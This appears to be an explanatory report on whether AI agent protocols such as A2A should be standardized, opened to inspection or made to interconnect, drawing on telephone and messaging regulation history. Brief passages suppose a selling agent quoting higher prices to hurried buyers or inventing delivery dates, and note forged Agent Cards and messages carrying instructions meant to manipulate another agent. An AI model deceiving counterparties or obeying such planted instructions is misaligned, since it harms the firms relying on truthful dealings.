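# Should the protocols that AI agents use to deal with each other be standardized and open to inspection?

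## What do AI agents send each other when they buy and sell?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or negotiating, for a person or firm, called its principal. Agents with different principals now find each other over the internet, exchange offers and sometimes pay. To do this they need a protocol, which is an agreed set of message formats and order of steps that let two systems communicate. A protocol's specification is the document that defines it precisely enough for others to implement it.

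Industry wrote most of the protocols that agents use today. Telephone companies also once controlled how their networks worked, until governments required them to connect with rivals, disclose how their exchanges signalled to one another, and build in access for the police. Whether the law should impose similar requirements on agent protocols depends partly on what information those protocols carry and what they leave out.

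Firms have ordered from each other by computer for decades, mostly using standardized electronic forms with a slot for each quantity and price. Agents need a looser format. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardizes much of the internet, defines an agent as software that decides while running which actions to take, which tools to use and which other agents to involve. Older software follows a path its programmers fixed in advance. Nobody can list in advance every question a selling agent might ask a buying agent, so the message format has to leave room for ordinary language.

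### One order, step by step

A firm that needs 200 office chairs might have its buying agent order them from a supplier's selling agent over A2A (Agent2Agent). This open protocol lets one agent discover another, give it a task and receive the result. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. By November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026). In A2A terms, the buying agent is the client and the selling agent is the server, or remote agent.

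The buying agent starts by fetching the supplier's Agent Card, a machine-readable description of the supplier's agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which the A2A Protocol Working Group maintains, requires every A2A server to offer one. The card is usually at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain. It must give the agent's name, a description, a version number, the addresses where the agent takes messages, the optional features it supports, the kinds of content it accepts and returns, and a list of skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and keyword tags. The chair supplier might list a single skill, "bulk furniture orders", with a two-sentence description. The card has no field for prices or terms of sale, and the field that names the company behind the agent is optional.

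The buying agent must already know the supplier's domain or find it in someone's catalog, because A2A has no standard registry. A2A also doesn't define what a skill means, so the buyer's AI model, or rules that its developers wrote, must match "we need chairs" to "bulk furniture orders." Rohit Ghumare, who has written a developer's guide for the foundation that now hosts A2A, observes that the sample requests in a skill entry are "closer to product copy than to documentation" (Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*), which makes the card partly an advertisement for a machine to read.

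An impostor can also forge a card by copying a trusted supplier's and changing only the address to which orders go. A2A offers an optional digital signature, which lets the buying agent check that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. Ghumare (2026) points out in the second part of *A2A v1.0* that even when the signature is valid, the buyer must still decide whether to do business with the organization behind that key.

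The buying agent must next authenticate itself by a method the card specifies, such as an API key (a long secret string) or OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. It gets its credentials outside A2A. In the chair case, the firm would have opened a trade account with the supplier beforehand, and the agent would attach the resulting credential to every request for the server to check. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves authorization rules to each agent's operator, so the supplier decides what an authenticated customer may do. The supplier may also give authenticated customers a more detailed card, which may vary by customer.

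The buying agent sends its first message, which has an identifier, a role (which marks it as coming from the client) and one or more parts. Here the only part is text: "Please supply 200 office chairs with adjustable arms, delivered to our Chicago office by January 29, and quote a price per chair that includes delivery."

The selling agent could answer a trivial request with a single message. An order of this size takes longer, so the selling agent creates a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier and a recorded state. A2A defines nine states. "Submitted" means the agent has received the task, and "working" means it is carrying the task out. "Completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" end the task, while "input required" and "authorization required" pause it. The ninth is a placeholder for an unknown state. The buying agent can wait on the open connection, ask for the state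 at intervals, receive a live stream of updates, or give the supplier an address for updates.

The chair task soon pauses, and its state changes to "input required". The selling agent attaches a note saying that the chairs cost $149 each, come in black or gray, and can be delivered on February 2 at the earliest. The buying agent replies in a new message with the same task identifier, asking for black chairs and offering to accept the later date at $142 a chair. The agents therefore haggle through a mechanism that A2A's designers built for requesting missing details. In the specification's example, the client asks for a flight and the remote agent asks for the origin and destination.

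The supplier accepts $142, which makes $28,400 in all, and its agent needs permission to charge that sum to the firm's account. The task's state changes to "authorization required", with a note explaining why. The buying agent can approve the charge if its principal has given it the power to, or pass the request to a person. If it is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain. Suppose the firm's purchasing manager has to approve anything above $25,000. She logs in to the supplier's website and approves the charge there. By default, the approval has to reach the selling agent outside the A2A exchange, because each agent in a chain could read a credential passed through it. The selling agent may then resume work without any further A2A message from the buyer, so the pause may be the only trace in the two agents' conversation of the step that commits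 the firm's money.

Reddy and colleagues propose that future protocols define this checkpoint in detail. The request for authorization would have to describe the action and its possible consequences, and the valid answers would include at least approval, denial and approval with changed parameters. If no answer came in time, the agent would have to halt that part of the job. A2A requires only an explanation in the selling agent's own words, and even that is optional if the two sides have settled the details elsewhere.

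Finally, the selling agent returns an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. Here it is an order confirmation, perhaps a PDF or a block of structured data, with the model, quantity, price and delivery date. The task moves to "completed" and accepts no more messages. If the firm later wants 20 more chairs, its agent has to open a new task and can cite the old one by its identifier.

### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves free

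The content of a protocol message is called its payload. The protocol is like a postal service, which sets rules for where the address goes and how large the envelope may be, while the sender decides what the letter says. The chair order divides into protocol and payload as follows.

| Object | Fields that A2A requires | What the companies write themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | Name, description, version, addresses, supported features, content types, skills | The wording of the description and of each skill |
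| Message | Identifier, role, parts | Everything inside the parts: the request, the offer, the counter-offer |
| Task | Identifier, status with one of the nine states | The note attached to a status, such as the $149 quote |
| Artifact | Identifier, parts | The order confirmation, with its price and terms |

A part must hold exactly one of four things: text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. Google Cloud's developer reference for the same message types, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, describes the last option as "arbitrary structured data", which means any arrangement of labels and values is allowed.

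Nothing in A2A itself marks a number as a price or a sentence as an acceptance. Its list of task states has no entry for "agreed", and "completed" means only that the selling agent has finished its work. Whether a contract exists, and on what terms, depends on the words the two agents exchanged. An inspector who saw only the required fields of the chair order would learn that a client opened a task, that the task paused twice, and that it was completed. The inspector would not see the goods, the quantity or the price, and might not see the times, because the timestamp on a status is optional.

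Companies can put more of a deal into structured fields by using A2A extensions, which are additions to the core protocol that anyone may define and that carry their own identifiers. The furniture trade could agree on an extension with numeric fields for quantity, unit price and delivery date, and a supplier could declare on its card that clients have to support it. Software could then read the main terms of a deal directly. But a seller could still add text that qualified the figures, and somebody would have to read it to know what the parties had agreed.

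### What the buyer cannot see

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The two agents work together based on what each declares and sends, and neither has to reveal its internal reasoning, memory or tools. When the selling agent writes that $142 is the lowest price it can offer, the buying agent receives only that sentence. The supplier may have instructed its agent never to go below $120. The agent may have looked up what this customer paid last year, or it may be quoting a higher price to buyers whose messages sound hurried. None of that would appear in an A2A message unless the selling agent put it there.

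Companies have good commercial reasons to want this design. A supplier is unlikely to let outside agents in if that would expose its costs and minimum price, and a buyer needs to keep its maximum price private. Opacity also lets two companies deal with each other without using the same AI model or software. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, say this independence makes A2A attractive for dealings between organizations. They also say it makes faults harder to diagnose, claims harder to verify, and liability harder to assign. They expect that serious commercial use will need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

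Transactions become even harder to inspect when agents delegate. The chair supplier's agent might ask a manufacturer's agent about stock and a haulier's agent about dates, each in a separate A2A task, and the buying agent would see neither exchange. If the chairs arrive three weeks late, the firm knows what its supplier promised, but not whether the haulier's agent gave a wrong date or the supplier's agent invented one.

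### Tools, payments and identity

A2A covers only the conversation between the two agents. To look up stock and prices, the selling agent would probably use MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open protocol that connects agents to tools and data. A tool here is a service, such as a stock database, that answers queries and need not be an agent. A supplier could instead skip the selling agent and offer buyers an ordering tool over MCP. The advertising industry already leans toward MCP. Rijo reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, the industry's standards body, use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries.

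Payments use separate protocols that run alongside A2A. AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) covers proof that a principal authorized a payment, and the Universal Commerce Protocol covers the steps of an online checkout. Both are outside the foundation that hosts A2A and MCP, according to Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)*.

Identity is the least settled matter. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, finds that the industry has largely converged on A2A for communication and MCP for access to tools, but that many schemes still compete to establish who an agent is and what its principal has allowed it to do. Edwards has a stake in this because he runs two companies in the identity business, but the chair order shows the gap. The scheme with the most downloads, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identifies the agent making a request. The supplier could not learn from it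 which firm the agent was acting for, or whether that firm had authorized it to spend $28,400.

### How much agents buy today

AI agents account for a very small share of trade. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed only about one order in 6,150 on Black Friday 2026, though more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, puts agents' orders between November 26 and 30 at 197 times the level of the previous peak season, an increase possible only from a base near zero. The average agent order on Forter's network was worth $218, against $98 for a direct purchase.

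Of the agent orders Forter counted in the week of November 23, 20% went through a commerce protocol. If that share also held for the orders behind Manic's ratio, which is a large assumption, about one in 31,000 Black Friday orders used the kind of protocol a new law would govern. An agent can also order without a protocol by using a shop's web pages as a person would, filling the cart and typing in the delivery address.

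AI agents are used far more for browsing than for buying. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, uses data from commercetools, an e-commerce platform, to report that traffic from AI shopping agents to shops on the platform quadrupled in a month. Trust may explain part of the gap. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites figures that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Retailers also disagree about how much access to give agents, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

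All these numbers come from consumer shopping, and none counts orders from one firm's agent to another's, like the one for the chairs. But they do suggest that the market is still forming. Rules written now would cost less to adopt because few companies have systems to rebuild, though lawmakers would have less evidence about what goes wrong.

### Five separate demands

People who want agent protocols to be "open" can mean quite different things. Five demands are worth distinguishing, because a law could impose any one of them without most of the others, and each would require something different from the chair supplier.

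*Publication of the specification* means that anyone can read the document that defines the messages. A developer the supplier has never met could then write a buying agent that formats requests correctly. A2A already meets this demand, since its specification is free to read. A supplier's private extension might not, so whoever writes a publication rule would have to decide whether it covers extensions.

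A *common standard* means that everyone in a given market uses the same protocol. Publication alone does not achieve this, because ten chair suppliers could publish ten different formats and the firm would have to pay for ten adapters. The rule would also have to name a version. Software written for version 0.3 of A2A cannot read the version 1.0 message format, and a server that supports only 1.0 answers an older client with an error. A standard could cover only the envelope, as A2A's core does, or it could also fix how an agent states a price and accepts an offer. Fixing these too would make deals easier to compare and check, but it would mean settling in advance what agents may usefully say to each other.

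The supplier could follow the A2A specification fully and still turn the buying agent away, either by declining to open an account for the firm or by rejecting every task the agent submits. A *duty to connect* would remove that freedom, wholly or on stated conditions. This is the demand at issue in Amazon's policy, because a retailer that blocks outside agents would keep blocking them whatever format they used. It also raises questions of price and security, because someone has to pay for serving the newcomers and bear the harm when one of them is malicious.

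A *duty to keep records* would require the supplier, the buyer or both to store what their agents sent each other, for a set time and in a form that an examiner could later use. The selling agent now determines which messages stay in a task's history, and A2A recommends audit trails but does not require them. A useful record of the chair order would have to include the payload (the $149 quote and the $142 counter-offer) and the purchasing manager's approval, which never passed through A2A. The duty would not give anyone outside the two companies a right to read the records.

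That right is *outside access to records*. Its holder might be a court hearing a dispute over late delivery, a competition authority that suspects several suppliers' agents of keeping prices up together, or an auditor the firm has hired. Access is of little use if nobody has kept records. Existing records show an outsider what the firm pays and how much its supplier will concede, which rivals of both would like to know. Even a full transcript of the chair order would not explain why the selling agent settled on $142. To learn that, an examiner would need the agent's internal logs and instructions, which no A2A message contains and which the supplier has the strongest reasons to protect.

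## What did regulators do when telephone and messaging networks would not connect?

Of these five demands, the duty to connect has the longest legal history. American officials first got a telephone company to accept it in 1913, and the European Union has applied it to messaging apps since 2024. Large networks resisted for much the same commercial reason each time, but the results differed widely.

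### Why a large network gains by refusing

A telephone is more useful when it reaches more people, which economists call a network effect. This gives almost everyone a reason to want separate networks joined, except sometimes the owner of the largest one.

Suppose a town has 1,000 telephone subscribers, 800 on network A and 200 on network B, the two networks don't connect, and each person a subscriber can call is worth one cent a month to that subscriber. The service is then worth $7.99 a month to someone on A, who can call 799 people, and $1.99 to someone on B, who can call 199. A can therefore charge $6 a month more than B without losing customers, which adds up to $4,800 a month across its 800 subscribers.

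If the networks connect, everyone can call 999 people. A's subscribers gain $2 each and B's gain $8 each, which leaves the town $3,200 a month better off. But the two services are then equally useful, so A can no longer charge more than B and loses its $4,800 premium. Competition will probably pass most of the new value on to subscribers. A therefore does better by refusing to connect, and its advantage may grow over time, because every subscriber who leaves B for A widens the gap.

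If each network had 500 subscribers, neither could charge a premium for being larger, and both could offer a better service by connecting. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro generalized this argument in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), finding that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society as a whole would gain from it.

In the example, every contact is equally valuable and nobody joins both networks. In practice, most people care about reaching a few dozen others, and in the early 1900s many American businesses joined two telephone networks and paid for two telephones on the same desk. A second messaging app costs its user very little, and a buying agent that can use several protocols may cost its principal little more than an agent that can use one. The case for forcing networks to connect weakens as the cost of joining several of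 them falls.

### AT&T's promise of 1913

After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies opened in the United States. By 1907 they had nearly as many telephones as AT&T's Bell companies. None of them could match AT&T's long-distance network. AT&T refused to connect most of them to it, and bought many of them.

In December 1913, with AT&T under threat from an antitrust suit, its vice president Nathan Kingsbury wrote to the attorney general with three promises, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its stake in Western Union, the telegraph company, and stop buying competing telephone companies. It would also let customers of independent telephone companies make calls over its long-distance lines, if their company built a line to connect to AT&T's, met its technical requirements and paid ten cents a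 call on top of the normal charge.

This duty to connect was partial, because AT&T did not promise to connect its local exchanges with a rival's exchange in the same town. Independents in towns that AT&T didn't serve gained a link to the rest of the country, but where an independent competed with AT&T, its customers still could not call neighbors on AT&T's network.

The ban on purchases soon weakened too. By 1917 the government was letting AT&T buy independents if it sold as many telephones as it acquired. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. Over the next 13 years the commission approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests. By 1934 AT&T had about four-fifths of the country's telephones. Americans could now call each other, mostly because AT&T had absorbed its competitors.

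Milton Mueller, a historian of telecommunications, argues in *Universal Service* (1997) that the telephone spread faster while rival networks refused to connect than it would have if they had been forced to connect early on. Each network needed to reach more people than the other, he says, so they raced to wire small towns and farms. If he is right, requiring networks to connect can slow their spread, especially when a market is young.

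The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Section 201(a) of the act lets the agency order carriers to connect their networks physically when it finds, after a hearing, that this is necessary. The FCC's *Advancing IP Interconnection* (2025) traces this power to an era when policymakers sought universal service through regulated monopoly. For decades the FCC could order AT&T to connect with competitors, but other policies left few competitors in the market.

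### Letting anyone's equipment attach

AT&T's tariffs, the published terms of its service, also barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device called the Carterfone that let someone on a telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio, such as a worker in an oil field. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset in its cradle, and the device passed sound between the telephone and the radio without a wired connection to the telephone line. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned customers that using one broke the tariff.

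In June 1968, the FCC struck down the ban on customers attaching their own devices to the telephone network. Customers could now attach a device that was useful to them and did not harm the network, but telephone companies could still prohibit equipment that caused actual harm.

AT&T then rewrote its tariffs to allow outside equipment only through a protective box, which the customer had to rent from the telephone company. This raised the price of every competing device and put a competitor in charge of installing it. The safety concern had some basis, since a National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1970 that a badly built device could put dangerous voltages on the line or disturb other people's calls. But the panel also concluded that technical standards, with a program to certify equipment against them, could protect the network in place of the boxes.

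The FCC adopted such a program in 1975, in rules known as Part 68. It took full effect in 1977, after opponents lost in court. A manufacturer tested its device against published limits, such as those on voltage and signal strength, registered it with the FCC, and could then sell it to anyone. Standard plugs and jacks let customers connect the device themselves.

After Part 68, many manufacturers sold answering machines, cordless phones, fax machines and modems. Some of these products existed before the rules, but the rules let a household buy a modem and dial an internet provider without asking the telephone company for permission or renting equipment from it. The rules required only that a device not harm the network or other users, so a telephone with terrible sound could pass. This left manufacturers free to design products that no regulator had thought of.

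Part 68 combined a published specification, a common standard for the plug and the electrical limits, and a duty to let compliant equipment connect. It is the clearest success of the cases here, but the problem was also easier. Modems and answering machines give people more reason to use the telephone network, and AT&T lost equipment sales but kept the advantage of its network's size.

### The 1996 duty to connect competing networks

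A court settlement broke up AT&T in 1984, separating its long-distance business from its local companies. The local companies remained monopolies. According to the FCC, they controlled 99.7% of local telephone service when Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

Section 251 of the Act set duties in three tiers:

- Every telecommunications carrier must connect, directly or indirectly, with other carriers.
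- Every local carrier must also, among other things, let customers keep their numbers when they switch and arrange payment with other carriers for completing each other's calls.
- Incumbents must negotiate connection agreements in good faith and let a competitor connect directly at any technically feasible point in their networks. The quality must at least equal what they give themselves, and the terms must be just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory. They must also rent competitors space in their buildings for the necessary equipment.

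If negotiations fail, a state regulator can arbitrate. Rural telephone companies are generally exempt from the third tier.

In the example town, a newcomer with 200 subscribers could now offer calls to all 999 other people from its first day. When one of its customers called a neighbor on the incumbent's network, the newcomer would carry the call to an agreed meeting point and the incumbent would complete it.

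Competitors' share of ordinary telephone lines rose from 4.3% at the end of 1999 to 18.5% at the end of 2004, by the FCC's counts. Much of this growth depended on a separate duty in section 251, which required incumbents to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. When the FCC cut back this duty in the mid-2000s, AT&T (by then a long-distance company) and its rival MCI stopped pursuing new household customers, and two incumbents bought them.

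Most of the argument about investment also concerns leasing. *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment?* (Crandall, Ingraham and Singer, 2004) found that competitors built relatively more of their own lines in states where leasing cost more, which suggests that cheap leases discouraged building. *Stimulating Investment and the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (Willig and colleagues, 2002) found that incumbents invested more where lease prices were lower, and attributed this to competition. AT&T, which wanted cheap leases, filed the Willig study with the FCC. Neither study isolates the effect of the duty to connect.

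Cable companies offer better evidence on that point. They already had wires into most American homes, so they had little need for leased lines, but their customers needed to be able to call everyone else and keep their old numbers. Some cable companies reached the telephone network through a competing carrier that held the connection rights, an arrangement the FCC confirmed in 2011 for companies selling voice calls over internet technology. Cable telephone service could hardly have become a lasting competitor if its customers couldn't call people on the incumbents' networks.

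The evidence on prices is less favorable, since basic local rates for households did not fall in the Act's first decade. Regulators had held those rates low for years and were moving charges from long-distance calls onto the monthly bill, so it is hard to tell how competition alone would have affected rates.

The payment rules also proved unexpectedly expensive. Under the Act, the caller's network paid the receiving network for completing the call. Some new carriers signed up dial-up internet providers, which received very long calls and made almost none. The FCC reported in 2001 that new carriers were on average completing 18 times as much traffic as they originated, and were billing about $2 billion a year for it, mostly for calls to internet providers. The FCC capped the payments, and in 2011 it began moving carriers to bill-and-keep, in which each network recovers its costs from its own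 customers.

Antitrust law could not easily have replaced section 251. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an incumbent did not violate antitrust law merely by failing to share its network as the 1996 Act required. American lawmakers who want companies to connect with competitors will usually need to require it by statute or regulation.

### The proposal to drop the incumbents' duty

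In October 2025 the FCC proposed to stop enforcing incumbents' duty to connect directly with competitors by December 31, 2028, along with the part of the building-space rule that supports it. All three commissioners approved the proposal (FCC, 2025). Every carrier would still have to connect with others directly or indirectly, but competitors would lose their specific rights to choose any feasible connection point in an incumbent's network and to receive equal quality there.

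The main reason is that the technology has changed. Older telephone networks use time-division multiplexing, which gives each call its own repeating time slots on a line. Newer ones send voice as packets using Internet Protocol (IP), like other internet traffic. By June 2024, 74.5% of residential and 80.2% of business wireline voice service used IP. The FCC has never applied the incumbents' special duty to IP-based voice networks, so a competitor can demand a connection in the old format but not in the new one. In the agency's view, this forces incumbents to keep obsolete switches running while spare parts run short and the technicians who understand them retire. Old equipment anywhere along a call's path also prevents caller ID verification, which works only on IP networks and is one of the main tools against illegal robocalls.

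The FCC's proposal cites AT&T's statement that it spends over $6 billion a year on its old copper networks, but this covers far more than equipment for connecting with competitors. The proposal also contrasts the incumbents' 99.7% share in 1996 with 3.1% today, but the newer figure counts only their old-style lines, as a share of all voice subscriptions. Since 73% of the incumbents' retail voice customers now use internet-based service, their total share is probably closer to 11%, which is still a large fall.

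USTelecom (2025), a trade group that represents incumbents, welcomed the vote as a way to speed up the move away from costly old networks.

INCOMPAS (2026), the trade group for competing carriers, accepts that the incumbents have lost most of their retail customers but argues that the FCC measured the wrong market. Carriers still have to exchange calls with each other, often inside buildings that incumbents own, and an incumbent with few retail customers can still control the place where that happens. One coalition of fiber companies told the FCC that its members keep equipment in about 350 of these buildings because they have no other practical location.

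INCOMPAS says the old technology survives because it earns the incumbents revenue. It reports that its members have asked for IP connections for years, and that incumbents have refused while charging more for old-style connections. In the most extreme example, Bandwidth, a competing carrier, reported that the incumbent Lumen raised the monthly price of a line used for 911 calls in Boise, Idaho, from $17.22 in August 2025 to $32,291.98 in December. T-Mobile reported that its costs for old-style connections had risen by well over 1,000% in five years.

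These numbers come from companies that want the duty kept and may have picked their worst bills. Many of the increases also followed changes to other rules, such as the leasing duty, so they are indirect evidence about this proposal. Even so, a price that rose almost 1,900-fold in four months suggests that the buyer had no alternative supplier.

Rural carriers take a middle position. NTCA (2026), which represents about 850 of them, would accept the end of the old duty once rules for IP connection are in place. It points out that calls to rural areas often failed for a decade, and that the problem eased only after Congress stepped in. General connection duties existed throughout that period but did not guarantee that calls would get through.

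NTCA is also concerned that a national company could insist on exchanging calls at a few sites hundreds of miles away, and a small carrier would have to pay to get its calls there. It proposes at least one default meeting point in each state. Carriers with universal service obligations would connect within their own service areas, or the other company would pay for the transport. Companies could still agree on other arrangements.

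The two sides are closer than their language suggests. NTCA notes that USTelecom itself proposed a light set of rules for IP connection. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the new duty must exist before the old one ends, where networks should meet, and who should pay.

The public record shows no decision on the proposal as of early December 2026. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), a final rule published in April, makes it easier for carriers to retire old networks but does not settle the connection duty. In July, the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Agenda and Panelists* (2026), a notice for a two-day workshop on the connection reforms, still described them as "proposed".

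### AOL's instant messaging

Messaging is a harder case for compulsory connection than the telephone, because people can install a second app for free and services add features quickly. The FCC faced both problems when AOL merged with Time Warner in 2001.

AOL ran the two most popular instant messaging services in the United States, AIM and ICQ, and blocked competitors from connecting to them. When Microsoft released a program in 1999 that could exchange messages with AIM users, AOL repeatedly changed its systems to block it. Time Warner owned cable lines that brought fast internet service to millions of homes. The FCC feared that AOL would use its lead in text messaging to dominate newer services, such as live video, that needed fast connections.

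The agency approved the merger in January 2001 but barred AOL from offering advanced services of this kind to its messaging users over Time Warner's lines until it met one of three conditions. AOL could adopt an industry-wide standard for exchanging messages, sign a contract to connect with one significant competitor, followed by two more within 180 days, or show that circumstances had changed enough to make the restriction unnecessary. The restriction did not require AOL to open ordinary text messaging, where it had its lead, to competitors.

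AOL never connected its service to a major competitor under this condition. It stayed out of the advanced video market and in 2003 asked the FCC to lift the condition. The FCC did so that August, finding that Microsoft and Yahoo had gained on AOL and that one company no longer seemed likely to dominate the market.

Opponents of compulsory connection can fairly point out that AOL's dominance faded anyway. Microsoft and Yahoo linked their own services in 2006, smartphone apps took over, and AOL closed AIM in 2017. The restriction may have contributed to this decline by keeping AOL out of video for more than two years while competitors developed. AOL's decline also didn't produce an open market, since WhatsApp, which became far larger than AIM had ever been, was closed too.

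### WhatsApp and the Digital Markets Act

The EU has tried a more direct approach with its Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places duties on large platforms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to connect, free of charge, with any competing service that asks. The gatekeeper must publish a reference offer that sets out the technical details and general terms. The connection must preserve the security that the gatekeeper gives its own users, including end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and recipient from reading a message. Users of both services can decide whether to take part.

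Article 7 requires gatekeepers to publish an offer to connect and to honor requests from competitors, but it doesn't create a common standard. Each gatekeeper writes its own offer, so a competitor that wants to reach two gatekeepers may have to build two different links. A small service can demand a connection but never has to accept one.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published in April with the law's first review, reports the results. Meta is the only company with designated messaging services, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. It published its offer for WhatsApp in March 2024 and for Messenger that November. The law phases in the features, so the offers at first covered only messages between two people. Group chats followed in September 2025, and voice and video calls are due in September 2027.

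Two services have connected to WhatsApp, both in November 2025. BirdyChat combines messaging with work tools, and Haiket specializes in voice messages that it transcribes as the user speaks. By the time of the review, other companies had expressed interest but had not connected, and no service had linked to Messenger. The Commission does not report how many people use either link.

The Commission concludes that the two launches confirm "demand for interoperability", but also that it is too early to judge the effect of Article 7. The second conclusion is easier to defend. Two startups in the 20 months after the duty took effect show that some developers want a connection, but not that many users do or that WhatsApp faces more competition.

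Several things may explain the low take-up. Until September 2025, a competitor's users could not join WhatsApp groups, where families and sports teams often make plans. A competitor must also do engineering work to connect securely, then persuade people who already have WhatsApp to install its app. Some established services don't want to connect at all. Threema, a Swiss app that advertises its privacy, said in 2024 that connecting to WhatsApp would conflict with its standards for protecting users.

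The review also had to consider whether Article 7 should cover social networks, so that someone on a small network could exchange posts with people on Facebook or Instagram. A study for the Commission, finished in December 2025, found this technically feasible, though the difficulty varied. Interviews and a survey in all 27 member states gave mixed evidence of demand. Consumers were more interested in adding outside services to a social network, such as a different company's content moderation, than in communicating across networks. The Commission decided it was too early to extend Article 7 to social networks.

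Consumer advocates disagreed. *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (Kirkwood, 2026) quotes Sebastien Pant of the European Consumer Organization, who called social media "the next frontier for the DMA" and wanted the Commission to act now. Low use of the WhatsApp links doesn't settle this dispute. If people stay with a network because their contacts are there, a new service that cannot offer group chats or calls is a poor test of whether they would leave.

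No regulator had to order Google to let people with addresses from tiny email providers write to Gmail users. Email uses open standards, which were in place before any one provider was large enough to gain by closing its service. The Commission chose not to designate Gmail or Outlook.com as gatekeeper services, partly because of these standards.

### When compulsory connection worked

Requiring networks to connect helped competition most when the requirement covered the service that competitors were trying to sell. The 1913 promise left out local calls between competing exchanges, and the AOL condition left out text messages. In both cases the large network kept the advantage that made refusing to connect profitable. Section 251 covered ordinary calls between direct competitors, and cable companies could enter the market with telephone service that reached everyone.

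It also helped when someone other than the network's owner decided which connections were safe. While AT&T set the terms, it could use its protective box to burden competitors. Part 68 replaced AT&T's judgment with limits that a laboratory could measure. This would be harder to do for AI agents. A test could check whether a buying agent formats its A2A messages correctly, but a correctly formatted message can still contain a plain-language offer that is fraudulent or includes instructions meant to manipulate the other agent. A supplier would need some right to refuse or disconnect a harmful agent, and a regulator would need a way to tell when the supplier was abusing that right.

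Regulators also needed default rules for the price and location of connections. A right to connect is worth little to a carrier that can't afford the line to the meeting point, and the $2 billion in annual bills for internet calls shows that a badly designed payment rule can attract companies that mainly want the payments. Article 7 makes connection free, which avoids haggling over fees and leaves the gatekeeper to bear its own costs. That may be reasonable for Meta, but a furniture supplier would have a stronger complaint if it had to use computing time to answer unlimited questions from strangers' agents.

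Even a well-designed duty to interconnect achieved little unless competitors had something else to offer. Cable companies already owned wires into people's homes, but BirdyChat and Haiket have to attract users with features alone, in a market where people can try another app and keep WhatsApp at no cost.

The duty also had to keep up with the technology. Congress wrote section 251 in general terms, but the FCC applied the section's strongest provision only to the older kind of network. Nearly 30 years later, two carriers with modern equipment may still convert a call to the old format to hand it over, and then convert it back. A law that required agents to accept a particular version of A2A could become outdated much faster, as the break between versions 0.3 and 1.0 suggests.

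## What happened when telephone signalling standards were disclosed?

A company with a legal right to connect to a telephone network still needs to know how that network's equipment sets up a call. When someone in Denver dials a number in Boston, the exchanges along the way must reserve a circuit, pass on the dialed digits, check whether the line in Boston is free, and record when the call starts and ends for billing. Engineers call the messages that coordinate these steps signalling.

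Companies that didn't carry calls also needed the signalling details. A firm that competed with the local telephone company in voicemail depended on the exchange to forward unanswered calls, identify which customer the caller had dialed, and turn on the stuttering dial tone that signals a waiting message. *Where Internet Service Providers and Telephone Companies Compete*, a 2001 guide by the FCC lawyer Cannon, lists call forwarding and stutter dial tone among the network features that mattered to such firms. If the telephone company changed the format in which its exchange identified the customer, a competitor's machines might file messages in the wrong mailbox until its engineers rewrote the software, while the telephone company's own voicemail staff could have prepared for the change months earlier.

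### The duty to announce changes

From 1966 the FCC dealt with this problem in the Computer Inquiries, a series of proceedings on how telephone companies could sell computer services over their own lines. In Computer II, decided in 1980, it made AT&T sell those services through a separate subsidiary. In Computer III, decided in 1986, it dropped that condition for companies that accepted other safeguards. Both sets of rules required disclosure of information about the network.

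According to the FCC's 1998 summary, the information that had to be disclosed under Computer II included message formats, error-correction procedures and signalling procedures, along with commercial details such as the price of a new network feature and where it would be available. A Bell company that passed such information directly to its own subsidiary had to give it to the subsidiary's competitors at the same time.

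Computer III required a carrier to begin disclosure at the "make/buy point", when it decided to make or buy a product whose design affected or relied on the connection to the network. Suppose a Bell company decided on January 1 to build voicemail equipment that used a new signalling message, and expected to launch it in 18 months. It had to announce the feature in January, give the technical details within 30 days to any competitor that signed a nondisclosure agreement, and publish them at least 12 months before the launch. If the company could be ready in eight months, it had to publish in January. If it could be ready in three, it still had to delay the launch until July, because the notice period could never be shorter than six months.

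Congress extended the idea in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Section 251(c)(5) requires every incumbent local telephone company to give reasonable public notice of changes that affect how others route calls over its network or whether their networks can work with it. The FCC's detailed rules begin at 47 CFR 51.325. The rule on content, reproduced in FindLaw's *Notice of network changes*, requires each notice to give the date, place and type of change, its foreseeable effects, and references to any protocols and signalling standards involved.

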